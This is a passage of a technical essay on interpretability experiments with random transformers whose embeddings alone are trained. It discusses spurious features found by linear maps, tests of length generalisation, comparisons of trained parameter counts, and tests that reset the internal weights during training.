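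A linear map can combine the two entries into one direction, (1, 1). Copying the woman's value along this direction into the man's run adds 1 to both entries. The second entry becomes 0.5, and the network switches from "is" to "are". Gender now appears to control whether the verb is plural, although the network never uses gender to decide this. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such false features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

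With random transformers, researchers can avoid training a map. For the marker swap proposed earlier for the lookup task, they can calculate the patch vectors directly from the embedding and the frozen matrices. A successful patch would be good evidence of a step-by-step mechanism. It would not show whether the mechanism was selected or programmed, because the result would be the same either way.

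#### Longer inputs

A test on longer inputs needs a fully trained transformer as a control, because fully trained transformers can also fail it. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that transformers computing parity (whether the number of ones is odd) handle somewhat longer sequences than they were trained on, but do not generalise to arbitrary lengths.

Wen and colleagues improved their models' accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 symbols by penalizing them during training whenever a balanced group of brackets at the start of a string changed their predictions for the rest. The same penalty could help a random transformer, and if the transformer still failed, the failure would be more informative.

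If a model succeeded on long strings of parentheses, that would suggest it uses a general procedure, but not necessarily a stored circuit, because uniform attention is in principle enough for the task.

#### Matching the number of trained parameters

Zhong and Andreas compare models of equal width, which gives the fully trained model far more trainable parameters. Their narrow models also allow a comparison in which the fully trained model has fewer. The parameter totals for a width of 16 are calculated from the published architecture. The random transformer on the parenthesis task has frozen position embeddings.

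| Task | Full training, width 16: trained parameters | Accuracy | Random transformer, width 1,024: trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 9,776 | 97.2% | 203,776 | 100% |
| Lookup | 16,384 | 12.0% | 626,688 | 100% |
| Decimal addition | 8,224 | 67.5% | 104,448 | 100% |
| Parentheses | 8,000 | 100% | 8,192 | 100% |

The two models have similar numbers of trained parameters only on the parentheses task, where both score perfectly. On modular addition, the fully trained model came within three percentage points of the frozen one with about a twentieth as many trained parameters. A fair comparison would use a fully trained network with a width of about 63 for decimal addition and about 149 for lookup.

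Researchers could also train fewer parameters without changing the frozen layers, by training a 64-entry vector for each token and position and expanding it to 1,024 entries with a fixed random matrix. If the random-features reading is right, modular addition should still work, because a few circles take up only a few entries and the random matrix would barely distort them.

Lookup should get worse, because the embedding would be limited to fewer directions. By the earlier estimate, a trained query can reach an attention score of about 13 against a generic key. The best possible score is proportional to the square root of the number of available directions, so with 64 directions it would fall to about 3.3. At that score, one position in the longest list would get only about 30% of the attention. Keys that also fit the frozen matrices could make up some of the difference.

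#### Following full training from the same start

Zhong and Andreas ask whether the mechanisms in random transformers gradually develop into those of fully trained ones, or whether full training uses "entirely different pathways". Researchers could test this by training every weight, starting from a random initialization on which embedding-only training succeeds. At intervals, they would restore the original random internals while keeping the trained embedding and unembedding.

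Resetting the trained internals to their initial random values would change little very early in training, because they have hardly moved. The reset is more useful as a test when the network first solves the task. If the network keeps most of its accuracy, full training began with something the random internals could already do. If accuracy collapses, the changes to the internals were essential by then.

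There is some indirect evidence that the two procedures differ. On modular addition, the ten largest components account for far less of the variance in the fully trained transformer's embedding than in the random transformer's. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also found that the map needed to match a language model perfectly to an algorithm became simpler as training progressed. This suggests that full training makes an algorithm easier to find in a network, but those models began with random embeddings, so the result does not show what their untrained internals could have done with trained embeddings.
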